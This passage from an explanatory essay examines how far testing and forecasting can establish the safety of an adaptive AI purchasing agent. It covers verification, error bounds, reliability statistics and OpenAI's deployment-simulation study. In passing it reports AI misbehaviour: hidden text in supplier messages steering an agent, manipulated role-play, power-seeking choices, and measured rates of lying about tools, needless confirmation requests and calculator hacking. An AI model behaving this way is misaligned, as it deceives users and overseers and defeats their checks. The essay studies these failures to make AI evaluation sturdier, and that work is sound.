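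The hospital could do something similar by letting the agent order only through a short program that checks each supplier against an approved list. Engineers can verify that program completely, so that no order placed through it can reach a banned supplier, whatever the network does. Franco and Gershenson write that whitelists and other guardrails can provide only imperfect safety. This objection is serious where an agent can write and run its own code, because no filter can recognise every disguised version of a dangerous program and still let all harmless programs through. It is much weaker where the agent has one narrow ordering tool. In either case, their result that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together remains a concern. For example, two departments' agents might each keep to a verified limit of $50,000 a month but together exceed a budget of $80,000.

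Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and conclude that designers should build guarantees into the architecture. One guarantee they want is that the model always stops after finitely many steps. This would remove the obstacle in the halting proof, though an agent can do plenty of harm before it stops. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that engineers can prove properties even of systems that modify themselves, provided that each modification comes with a proof. Such methods work for properties with exact definitions, such as whether an item is on a list, but nobody has exactly defined a good purchase for patients.

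### How far error can rise between tests and use

Since certainty about every input is usually out of reach, the hospital might settle for a low error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much worse a classifier, a rule that answers yes or no, can do in use than in tests. Part of the hospital's agent might be such a classifier, which labels each supplier's offer as acceptable or unacceptable. With large enough samples, the limit is:

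error in use ≤ error in tests + ½d + λ

The letter d stands for the distance between test inputs and inputs in use. Any two rules the classifier could have learned disagree on some fraction of test inputs and some fraction of inputs in use. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1.

The best shared rule is the single rule with the lowest sum of error in tests and error in use, and λ (lambda) is that sum.

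The limit comes from adding up three facts. In use, the classifier can be wrong only where it disagrees with the shared rule or where the shared rule is itself wrong. The two can disagree at most ½d more often in use than in tests. In tests, they disagree at most as often as the sum of their error rates there.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance by training another classifier, here called the separator, to tell test inputs from inputs in use. If the separator does no better than guessing, the two kinds of input look alike. One minus the sum of its error rates on the two kinds is at most ½d. In the invented cases below, the hospital's classifier errs on 4 per cent of test offers.

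| Change between tests and use | Half the distance | λ | Limit on error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers hardly change; the separator errs on 48% of each kind | 0.04 | 0.03 | 11% |
| Suppliers' agents adopt a new message format; the separator errs on 5% of each kind | 0.90 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Offers stay the same, but a budget cut reverses 60% of the correct answers | 0 | at least 0.60 | at least 64% |

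(The first row assumes that the separator's figure equals ½d. In the second row, a larger true distance would only raise the limit.)

An upper limit of 97 per cent on the classifier's error rate is useless because it excludes almost nothing. The classifier might err on only 4 per cent of offers in the new format if the format is unrelated to which offers are good. An uninformative limit reflects ignorance about what will happen and is not evidence that the classifier will fail.

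For an adaptive agent, the limit is probably almost always uninformative. Suppose the agent's stored notes count as part of its input. The agent had no notes on release day and has 400 in November, so a separator can distinguish the two situations without error. Half the distance is then 1, and the limit exceeds 100 per cent even if the notes never affect a decision.

The formula above leaves out a further allowance for sampling. In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with a simple rule based on 1,600 common words and word pairs. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives an allowance of about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for the limit to be numerically meaningful. However, classifiers trained on reviews of products with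 a greater measured distance from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. The distance could therefore help the hospital rank several changes by how worrying they are, once the hospital has examples of each.

The hospital has no such examples before release. It cannot train a separator without offers from next November, and if it guessed at those offers, it would measure only the distance to its guess. λ is even harder to estimate because that requires knowing the correct answers in use. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. They treated λ as negligible for reviews, reasoning that words of praise stay positive whatever the product. If the hospital also treats λ as negligible, it assumes that what makes an offer good will not change by next year.

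Rosenfeld and Garg found that limits based on distances of this kind are usually uninformative in practice, and proposed a tighter limit in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). Their method looks for a second classifier that agrees with the original on test inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search underestimates this disagreement, the resulting limit can be lower than the true error. The method also needs deployment inputs, so it cannot replace the missing data.

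### Predicting an agent that is better at the task

Another argument applies even if the rules and inputs are completely known. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play just as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves. The idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a superhuman mind.

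The argument is sound, but it has limits. A weak player can still predict many of a stronger player's moves, such as the recapture of a queen. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts the claim to prediction "without machine aid", and Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its every move by running an identical copy. The argument also doesn't work in a small, closed game such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

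Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could also make them, and would therefore be just as smart. The weak step is the assumption that whoever can predict a decision could also have reached it independently. Someone with a copy of the system, or with a year to work out what it decides in a second, might predict the decision without being as smart. The claim is also limited to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

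An agent can also be hard to predict without being smarter than its principal. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that a less competent system may surprise people if it searches among options that people handle badly. The purchasing agent might be a poor negotiator and still find an odd combination of bulk discounts that no human buyer would have considered.

Designers face this limit whenever they approve a system more capable than they are, and an AI agent designing its own successor would face it too. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment theory, call an agent's reasoning about its more intelligent future versions *Vingean reflection*. In the summary printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that this reasoning has to be abstract, because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail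 would be as smart as the successor.

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts verifying a military drone with verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to check that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has far more freedom to invent strategies, so a designer cannot go through every scenario in advance to see what it would do.

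Formal proof has its own difficulty. An agent might try to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that the successor thinks as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. Results from mathematical logic show that a formal system that trusts itself in this way becomes inconsistent. The agenda calls this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, so the obstacle concerns one model of trust between agents and does not rule out every kind of justified trust.

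### Predicting outcomes instead of moves

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky base their account of safety on the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers could not foresee its moves but rightly expected it to win. The designer of a toaster pictures bread in the slot and makes that situation safe, though the toaster may catch fire if somebody inserts a cloth. Nobody could design a general-purpose AI that way, because it will work in situations that neither its designers nor its users pictured. Its specific behaviour may be unpredictable even if the programmers do everything right, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that assurance of safety has to come from verifying "what the system is trying to do".

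Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how an outcome can be more predictable than the moves that lead to it. An observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast for any single turn is identical for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, she thinks it saw something she missed, but she would see the same move by RandomBlue as a blunder. She bases her belief about the result on what she knows of Deep Blue's aim and skill, which her list of probabilities does not include.

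The hospital could similarly predict that its agent will keep the wards supplied at a fair price, without knowing which supplier it will choose on a given Tuesday. But this reasoning is unusually safe in chess, because the rules never change, the programmers wrote the aim of winning into Deep Blue's code, and nothing off the board matters. A hospital also cares about how its gloves were obtained. As Yampolskiy observes, many paths lead to any desired result, and most of them have unwanted side effects. The hospital's forecast could be correct even if the agent bought from a supplier that uses forced labour.

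The purchasing agent's goal is also much harder to establish. Its weights do not contain a readable statement of the goal, so the hospital would have to infer it from behaviour. Suppose that in every test the cheapest supplier also delivered on time, and the agent always chose it. The agent may be seeking the lowest price, or the lowest price among reliable suppliers. Both goals fit every test, but they lead to different orders when the cheapest supplier is unreliable. The experiment on shortcuts by Shao and colleagues had a similar problem, because the models made harmful choices only once they had histories of past feedback.

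Even perfect knowledge of an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) suppose that an observer knows what an agent is maximising and has watched it long enough to know the effects of all its decisions in one environment. They also suppose that the agent is competent, meaning that its own beliefs about those effects are correct. But the observer cannot see the agent's world model, its internal picture of what causes what.

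In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two patients in five have good blood pressure, which also affects the result. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two world models fit everything the observer has seen, but they imply opposite choices:

| Good results per five patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Better choice |
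|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, in both models | 2 | 3 | Treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, in model A | 1 | 4 | Treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, in model B | 4 | 2 | Treatment 0 |

The models can differ because three of the five patients were never observed with good blood pressure. The agent must have some belief about how those patients would respond, but its past behaviour doesn't reveal what that belief is. Bellot and colleagues prove a similar limit for fairness and harm, showing that nobody can infer from behaviour alone how harmful an agent believes its decisions to be. They take this as a reason to work on designing world models and on finding out what they contain.

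The example shows that knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. But it is a mathematical construction, so it is not evidence of how often real agents have such misleading histories.

### Which forecasts survive

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a decision in a new environment, even if several others remain possible. In the medical example, however, the observer can exclude neither treatment, since their possible success rates overlap. Treatment 1 will succeed with the second drug for at least two patients in five, because two with good blood pressure have already responded well. By the same reasoning, treatment 0 will succeed for between one and four.

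Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and that patients who had good blood pressure and were treated successfully made up 70 per cent of the whole population under treatment 1 and 40 per cent under treatment 0. The other 10 per cent of patients, whose outcomes with good blood pressure were not observed, could raise treatment 0's success rate to at most 50 per cent, which is still below treatment 1's minimum of 70 per cent. The observer can therefore be sure that a competent agent will not choose treatment 0. In general, the more common the new conditions were in the old environment, the more decisions an observer can exclude. This guarantee holds only while the agent keeps the same goal and world model, so new beliefs in its memory could invalidate it.

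Exact prediction is still possible when the hospital can run a copy of the agent. Given the same weights, stored notes, input and random draws, the copy will take the same action as the original, however clever the agent is. The hospital could use a copy to learn how the agent would answer an offer that already exists, but not how it will answer one next November, because neither that offer nor the agent's notes from the intervening months exist yet.

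A system's broad behaviour can sometimes be predicted even when its details can't. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose detailed behaviour can only be worked out by running them step by step. They found that the larger-scale behaviour of some of these systems is predictable. Yampolskiy concludes that perfectly safe AI will never be possible, but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

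The hospital's most secure forecasts do not depend on the agent's choices. For example, it can predict that no order will go to an unapproved supplier, because its ordering program enforces the approved list. A forecast of the agent's monthly spending is less secure because it assumes that future months will resemble past ones. The hospital has the least evidence for predicting which approved supplier the agent will choose in a shortage unlike any it has experienced.

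## How much can testing before release establish?

Suppose the hospital tests what its purchasing agent will choose by giving it 3,000 trial requests before release. Staff check every order and find no serious mistakes, such as a breathing tube of the wrong size. This result supports a definite claim about the agent's failure rate, but a weaker one than the hospital might expect.

### The 3/n bound

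Let p be the probability that the agent makes a serious mistake on any one request. It gets n independent requests right with probability (1 − p)^n, the formula from which Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also start. If p is large, a clean run of tests would take a lot of luck. With 95 per cent confidence, the hospital can reject every p that would have made a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value it cannot reject satisfies

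(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 200 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 4 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 41 years |

After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the agent's true error rate may be far below one in a thousand, but the trials alone can't show that. A single mistake in n trials raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then repairs the agent, the earlier trials are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the old version.

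Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

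A purchasing agent is easier to test because the number of trials matters, not the time they take. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The hospital could run many copies of its agent on simulated requests and finish three million trials in far less than 41 years. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing the answer. If a buyer needs two minutes to check an order, checking three million would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years.

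### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it on evidence. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. Failures occur at some constant average rate, and the observer began by regarding every rate as equally plausible. After averaging over all possible rates, weighted by how well they fit the clean record, the observer should believe that the program will run for a further time t without failure with probability

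t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so six months without a serious mistake support only a 50 per cent probability of another six months without one. The probability is 86 per cent for the next month and 20 per cent for the next two years. The calculation agrees with the 3/n bound, since it leaves a 5 per cent probability that the failure rate is above 3/t₀.

An observer with good reason for optimism can start from a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief rather than on the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, and is prepared to test it for a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the program has those odds before the test begins.

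The belief that a new system will be excellent might rest on its maker's record. If a development method has produced an excellent system in each of n attempts, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next system will be excellent is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, it is 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this formula was probably optimistic, because the new system may differ from the earlier ones in an important way.

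A remaining doubt of 10 per cent can outweigh everything else, as Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows with new airliners. Suppose 90 per cent of properly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10 per cent turn out to have one of 10⁻². For a passenger who knows only that the model is new and certified, the risk is bounded by

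0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This risk is ten thousand times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the bad models. A model with an accident probability of 10⁻² would almost certainly crash within 1,000 flights, so after 1,000 safe flights the risk on the next one falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Moderately bad models are harder to detect. If the bad 10 per cent instead had an accident probability of 10⁻⁴, 1,000 safe flights would reduce the overall risk by less than a tenth.

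Strigini therefore sees value in backup claims, which limit the risk even if the main claim is wrong. The hospital's verified ordering program supports such a claim because it rules out orders from banned suppliers. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose that a new type of system should start on a small scale and expand as its record of safe operation grows.

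Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Computers had become fast enough to run very long simulated tests, but this only replaced one source of doubt with others, such as whether the simulation and the program that checks the test results could be trusted. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B, an earlier British reactor.

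Some readers had cited the 1993 paper for a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never given one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it and how confident people need to be. They now wanted more attention to confidence, because a claimed failure rate is of little use without the probability that the claim is true.

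### A known operational profile and an unchanging system

All these figures assume that the trials follow the *operational profile* (the relative frequency of each kind of input in real use) and that the system in use is the same one that was tested, but neither assumption holds for an adaptive agent.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 0.01 per cent of ordinary requests and 2 per cent of requests during a shortage. Testers draw 3,000 requests from a calm year, when 1 per cent of requests came during shortages. They have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no serious mistakes, in which case they will report an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If a bad winter then raises the share of shortage requests to 20 per cent, the failure rate becomes 0.41 per cent, about four times the bound. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one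 environment into its reliability in another.

A careful hospital could include more shortages in its tests and weight the results by how often it expects shortages to occur. This works when the agent's behavior doesn't affect how often a situation arises, but suppliers' agents adapt to what the purchasing agent accepts. A discounted offer of a year's supply might therefore make up one in 500 test offers but one in 20 real offers by the following spring.

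The other assumption fails because the agent takes notes. If testers wipe its memory after each trial, the 3,000 trials are independent, but all of them describe the agent as it is on release day. If testers let the notes accumulate, the trials affect one another. Suppose they run 30 sequences of 100 requests, and one bad early note can spoil a whole sequence. In the worst case they have 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the bound is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a hospital that wanted to show that the agent goes wrong in at most one year out of a hundred would need about 300 simulated years, each with realistic suppliers who respond to what the agent does.

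Butler and Finelli explain in a footnote that if a system's failure rate varies over time, testers must put the system into a random state typical of each moment of interest and test it there, which takes even more trials. Testers cannot do this for the purchasing agent because its later notes do not exist yet.

The same assumptions cause trouble for self-driving cars. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) pointed out that inferences from accident-free driving assume that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also concedes that this assumption is normally wrong, but defends the calculation because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions must be overoptimistic. The hospital can use the 3/n bound in the same way. If a vendor claims an error rate of one in a million based on 10,000 error-free tests, the claim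 is unsupported even for an agent that never changes, because those tests cannot rule out a rate of three in 10,000.

### Choosing the tests and judging the results

Testers seldom rely on random sampling alone. They usually divide the inputs into equivalence classes, whose members they expect the system to handle in the same way, and try one or a few from each. For a program that adds delivery charges, it may be enough to test one order below the threshold for free delivery, one above it and one exactly on it.

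Richard and colleagues show how this fails for agents. In one of their military scenarios, an agent proposes two unit reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts proposals by form would put both in the class "reassignment of a unit" and might examine only the harmless one. The hospital's testers could make the same mistake with the class "change of supplier", which would cover both a new brand of paper towel and a new maker of heart valves.

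Finer classes help, but the consequences of an action depend on its circumstances, and an agent partly chooses what it knows about them. For example, testers might run the same requests with and without a simulated shortage to see whether shortages cause mistakes. If the agent consults different websites during the shortage and makes more mistakes, the testers can't tell whether the pressure of the shortage or the websites caused them. Richard and colleagues recommend repeated trials and deliberately hostile tests in such cases, but if errors depend on one another, repeated trials can make the results look more certain than they are.

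One paper draws on 240 documented testing practices to identify eight assumptions about the system under test that established methods depend on, and it argues that agents weaken all eight. The argument is based mainly on descriptions of the methods, and the paper includes no experiments. It argues that broad claims about a whole system lack support, but that mature methods could support narrower ones, such as that the agent obeys certain constraints while it runs or that its results vary by a known amount from run to run.

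Even with a well-chosen test, somebody has to decide whether the agent passed, which software engineers call the *oracle problem*. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same request can have several acceptable answers, and these may depend on who is asking. If the hospital's agent receives identical requests for gloves and buys from supplier A on Monday and supplier B on Tuesday, both orders may be good. A test that accepts only supplier A would wrongly fail the second order, and one that accepts any glove supplier would miss a bad contract.

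Testers who don't know the right answer can sometimes still check how an agent's answers relate to each other. Huo and colleagues point to metamorphic testing, which looks for properties that should hold across several runs. For example, the agent should choose the same supplier when testers list the options in a different order. A changed choice reveals a fault even if nobody knows which supplier was best, but an agent that makes the same bad choice every time will pass.

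The final order may also not show how the agent arrived at it. The agent might have bought the right gloves at a fair price after disclosing the hospital's stock levels to three suppliers. Huo and colleagues therefore want tests to cover the agent's *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool use and observations. They note that there is no settled formal definition of an acceptable trajectory, and no widely accepted measure of whether a set of tests is large or varied enough. In the open-source agent projects for which they cite figures, only 7 to 8 per cent of tests covered matters such as security, speed or resilience.

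An imperfect judge also loosens the 3/n bound. If the hospital uses a second language model that spots four mistakes in five, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. That is tolerable, but it assumes the judge is equally likely to spot every kind of mistake. If the judge never checks the renewal clause of a contract, even a million clean trials provide no evidence about mistakes there. False alarms also create work for staff. If the judge wrongly flags one good order in a thousand, they would have 3,000 orders to review after three million trials.

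### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Counting passes and failures discards information about how likely an agent is to fail. A single test probably won't distinguish an agent that has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a bad contract from one that would never accept it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure such probabilities directly and use them to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

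A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Testers can estimate it by running the query many times or, if the behaviour is a particular piece of text, calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Most queries in a test have tiny elicitation probabilities, and the method extrapolates from the few that have larger ones.

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
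2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share S of all queries would score higher. With 1,000 test queries, the top score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth for about one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

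The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expected this form by analogy with how language models improve during training, but the analogy does not prove that the form applies.

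The method uses only ten scores because ordinary queries provide little information about extreme ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that estimators of this type rely on the small part of a sample that is relevant for extrapolation. The drawback is that ten scores depend heavily on chance.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 supplier messages and estimates the probability that each message would lead the agent to accept a contract it should refuse. The highest probability is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000, and the eight in between lie exactly on the line. The fit then gives a = −8.00 and b = −22.38.

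| Messages | Score that one message in this many exceeds | −log₁₀ p | Probability of accepting the bad contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | −2.22 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (observed) | −1.93 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The third column shows the pattern most simply. Each tenfold increase in messages multiplies −log₁₀ p by 0.75.

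The most dangerous of 100,000 messages would therefore mislead the agent about 2 per cent of the time. The total risk is greater, because many less dangerous messages add to it. If the line held for every message, the agent would accept about 0.8 bad contracts on average, and the chance of at least one would be slightly over one half. If the agent had instead passed a pass-or-fail test on all of the same 1,000 messages, the 3/n bound would allow as many as 300 bad contracts. The forecast is far more precise, but unlike the bound, it depends on the line continuing far beyond the data.

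Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with the results on the rest. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 different standing instructions for a model and measured how often it chose a harmful answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would increase its own power. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

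| Measure | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of dangerous instructions: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Highest probability of a harmful choice: average absolute error | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frequency of instructions that lead to a harmful choice: average error, in powers of ten | 1.05 | 4.10 |

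For dangerous instructions, 86 per cent of forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all test sizes the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the remaining 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these misses must have involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error stayed below 0.02 in every setting. The difference between a probability of 10⁻¹² and one of 10⁻⁸ matters little to a hospital unless it expects hundreds of millions of messages.

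Such rare events are hard to measure directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts like those in real use, loses resolution once events are rare enough. Extrapolation avoids this problem, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that it assumes the fitted line stays nearly straight up to the scale of deployment and the test set includes the kinds of query that will score highest in use.

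The second assumption is more worrying for the hospital. Suppose one supplier message in 20,000 contains hidden text that makes the agent accept the contract 60 per cent of the time. A test of 1,000 messages has a 95 per cent chance of containing no such message, in which case it would still produce the forecast of 2 per cent. A deployment of 100,000 messages would contain about five of them. Fitting a better line to the same ten points would not reveal the problem, though running more trials from the same source eventually would.

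Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. To correct this, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large mock deployment, and trained the model itself so that the forecast from the test would match the results in the mock deployment. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in a game where a model had to protect a password and in a simulated grid with rare traps. The method helps least with kinds of input that nobody has seen, because the training set has to be large enough to contain the rare kinds.

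Jones and colleagues did not study queries drawn from a different distribution. They hoped that past queries would often represent future ones, but acknowledged that attackers adapt to a model and that people will use it in new settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but it randomly assigned 30 per cent of its 7,725 queries to evaluation and 70 per cent to deployment. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so for nearly every deployment query, the evaluation group contained another paraphrase of the same original.

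For an adaptive agent, the elicitation probability of a message also depends on the agent's notes. In Shao and colleagues' experiment on shortcuts, agents made harmful choices only when they had the histories, so tests without the histories would have provided almost no data for a forecast. The hospital could treat each pair of a message and a set of notes as one query and fit the line to those pairs, but it would again need a representative sample of the agent's future notes.

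## Can behaviour in use be forecast from earlier use?

After a year of purchasing, the hospital has a record of real requests, real offers and the agent's notes, none of which existed at release. If the vendor wants to put a newer model in the agent, the hospital can test that model on the record. The record is a sample of the operational profile, which testers would otherwise have to guess.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the general performance of large models was predictable but their specific abilities, inputs and outputs were not. As developers add computing power, data and parameters, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, so they can calculate the improvement in advance. Individual skills can appear much more abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer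 than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Ganguli and colleagues compared forecasting a model's behaviour to forecasting the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a whole season. They also pointed out that some behaviour appears only when somebody supplies the right input. For example, after a company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, players manipulated the model into discussing any subject they liked.

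For many purposes, the hospital would need only a seasonal average, such as how often the agent will accept a bad contract over the winter. The smooth curves of 2022 don't show whether anyone can forecast that rate, because they plot average error over a vast range of text, not the frequency of one kind of mistake. In 2026, OpenAI tried to forecast such frequencies.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

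Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new versions of the model behind ChatGPT would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
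3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The old conversations supply the forecast of circumstances, and running the new model shows how it responds to them. If h is the opening of a conversation,

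forecast = average of P(new model misbehaves | h), over openings h from the old model's conversations

actual rate = average of P(new model misbehaves | h), over openings h from the new model's conversations

The two are equal if people bring the same conversations to both models and the simulated conditions match the real ones.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations, with account details removed, between users and GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and nine were mainly kinds of dishonesty or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

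### Accuracy against two simpler forecasts

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the categories.

| Direction of change, in the nine shared categories | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
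|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Rate changed less | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well, and it was still right for 84 per cent of them when the researchers included all 20 categories. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. The difficult prompts gave six wrong predictions for large changes, three of them in the extremism category. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so they gave no direction, and the researchers counted that as wrong.

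For the rates themselves, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. That seems good until one compares it with the laziest possible forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 were as follows:

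| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

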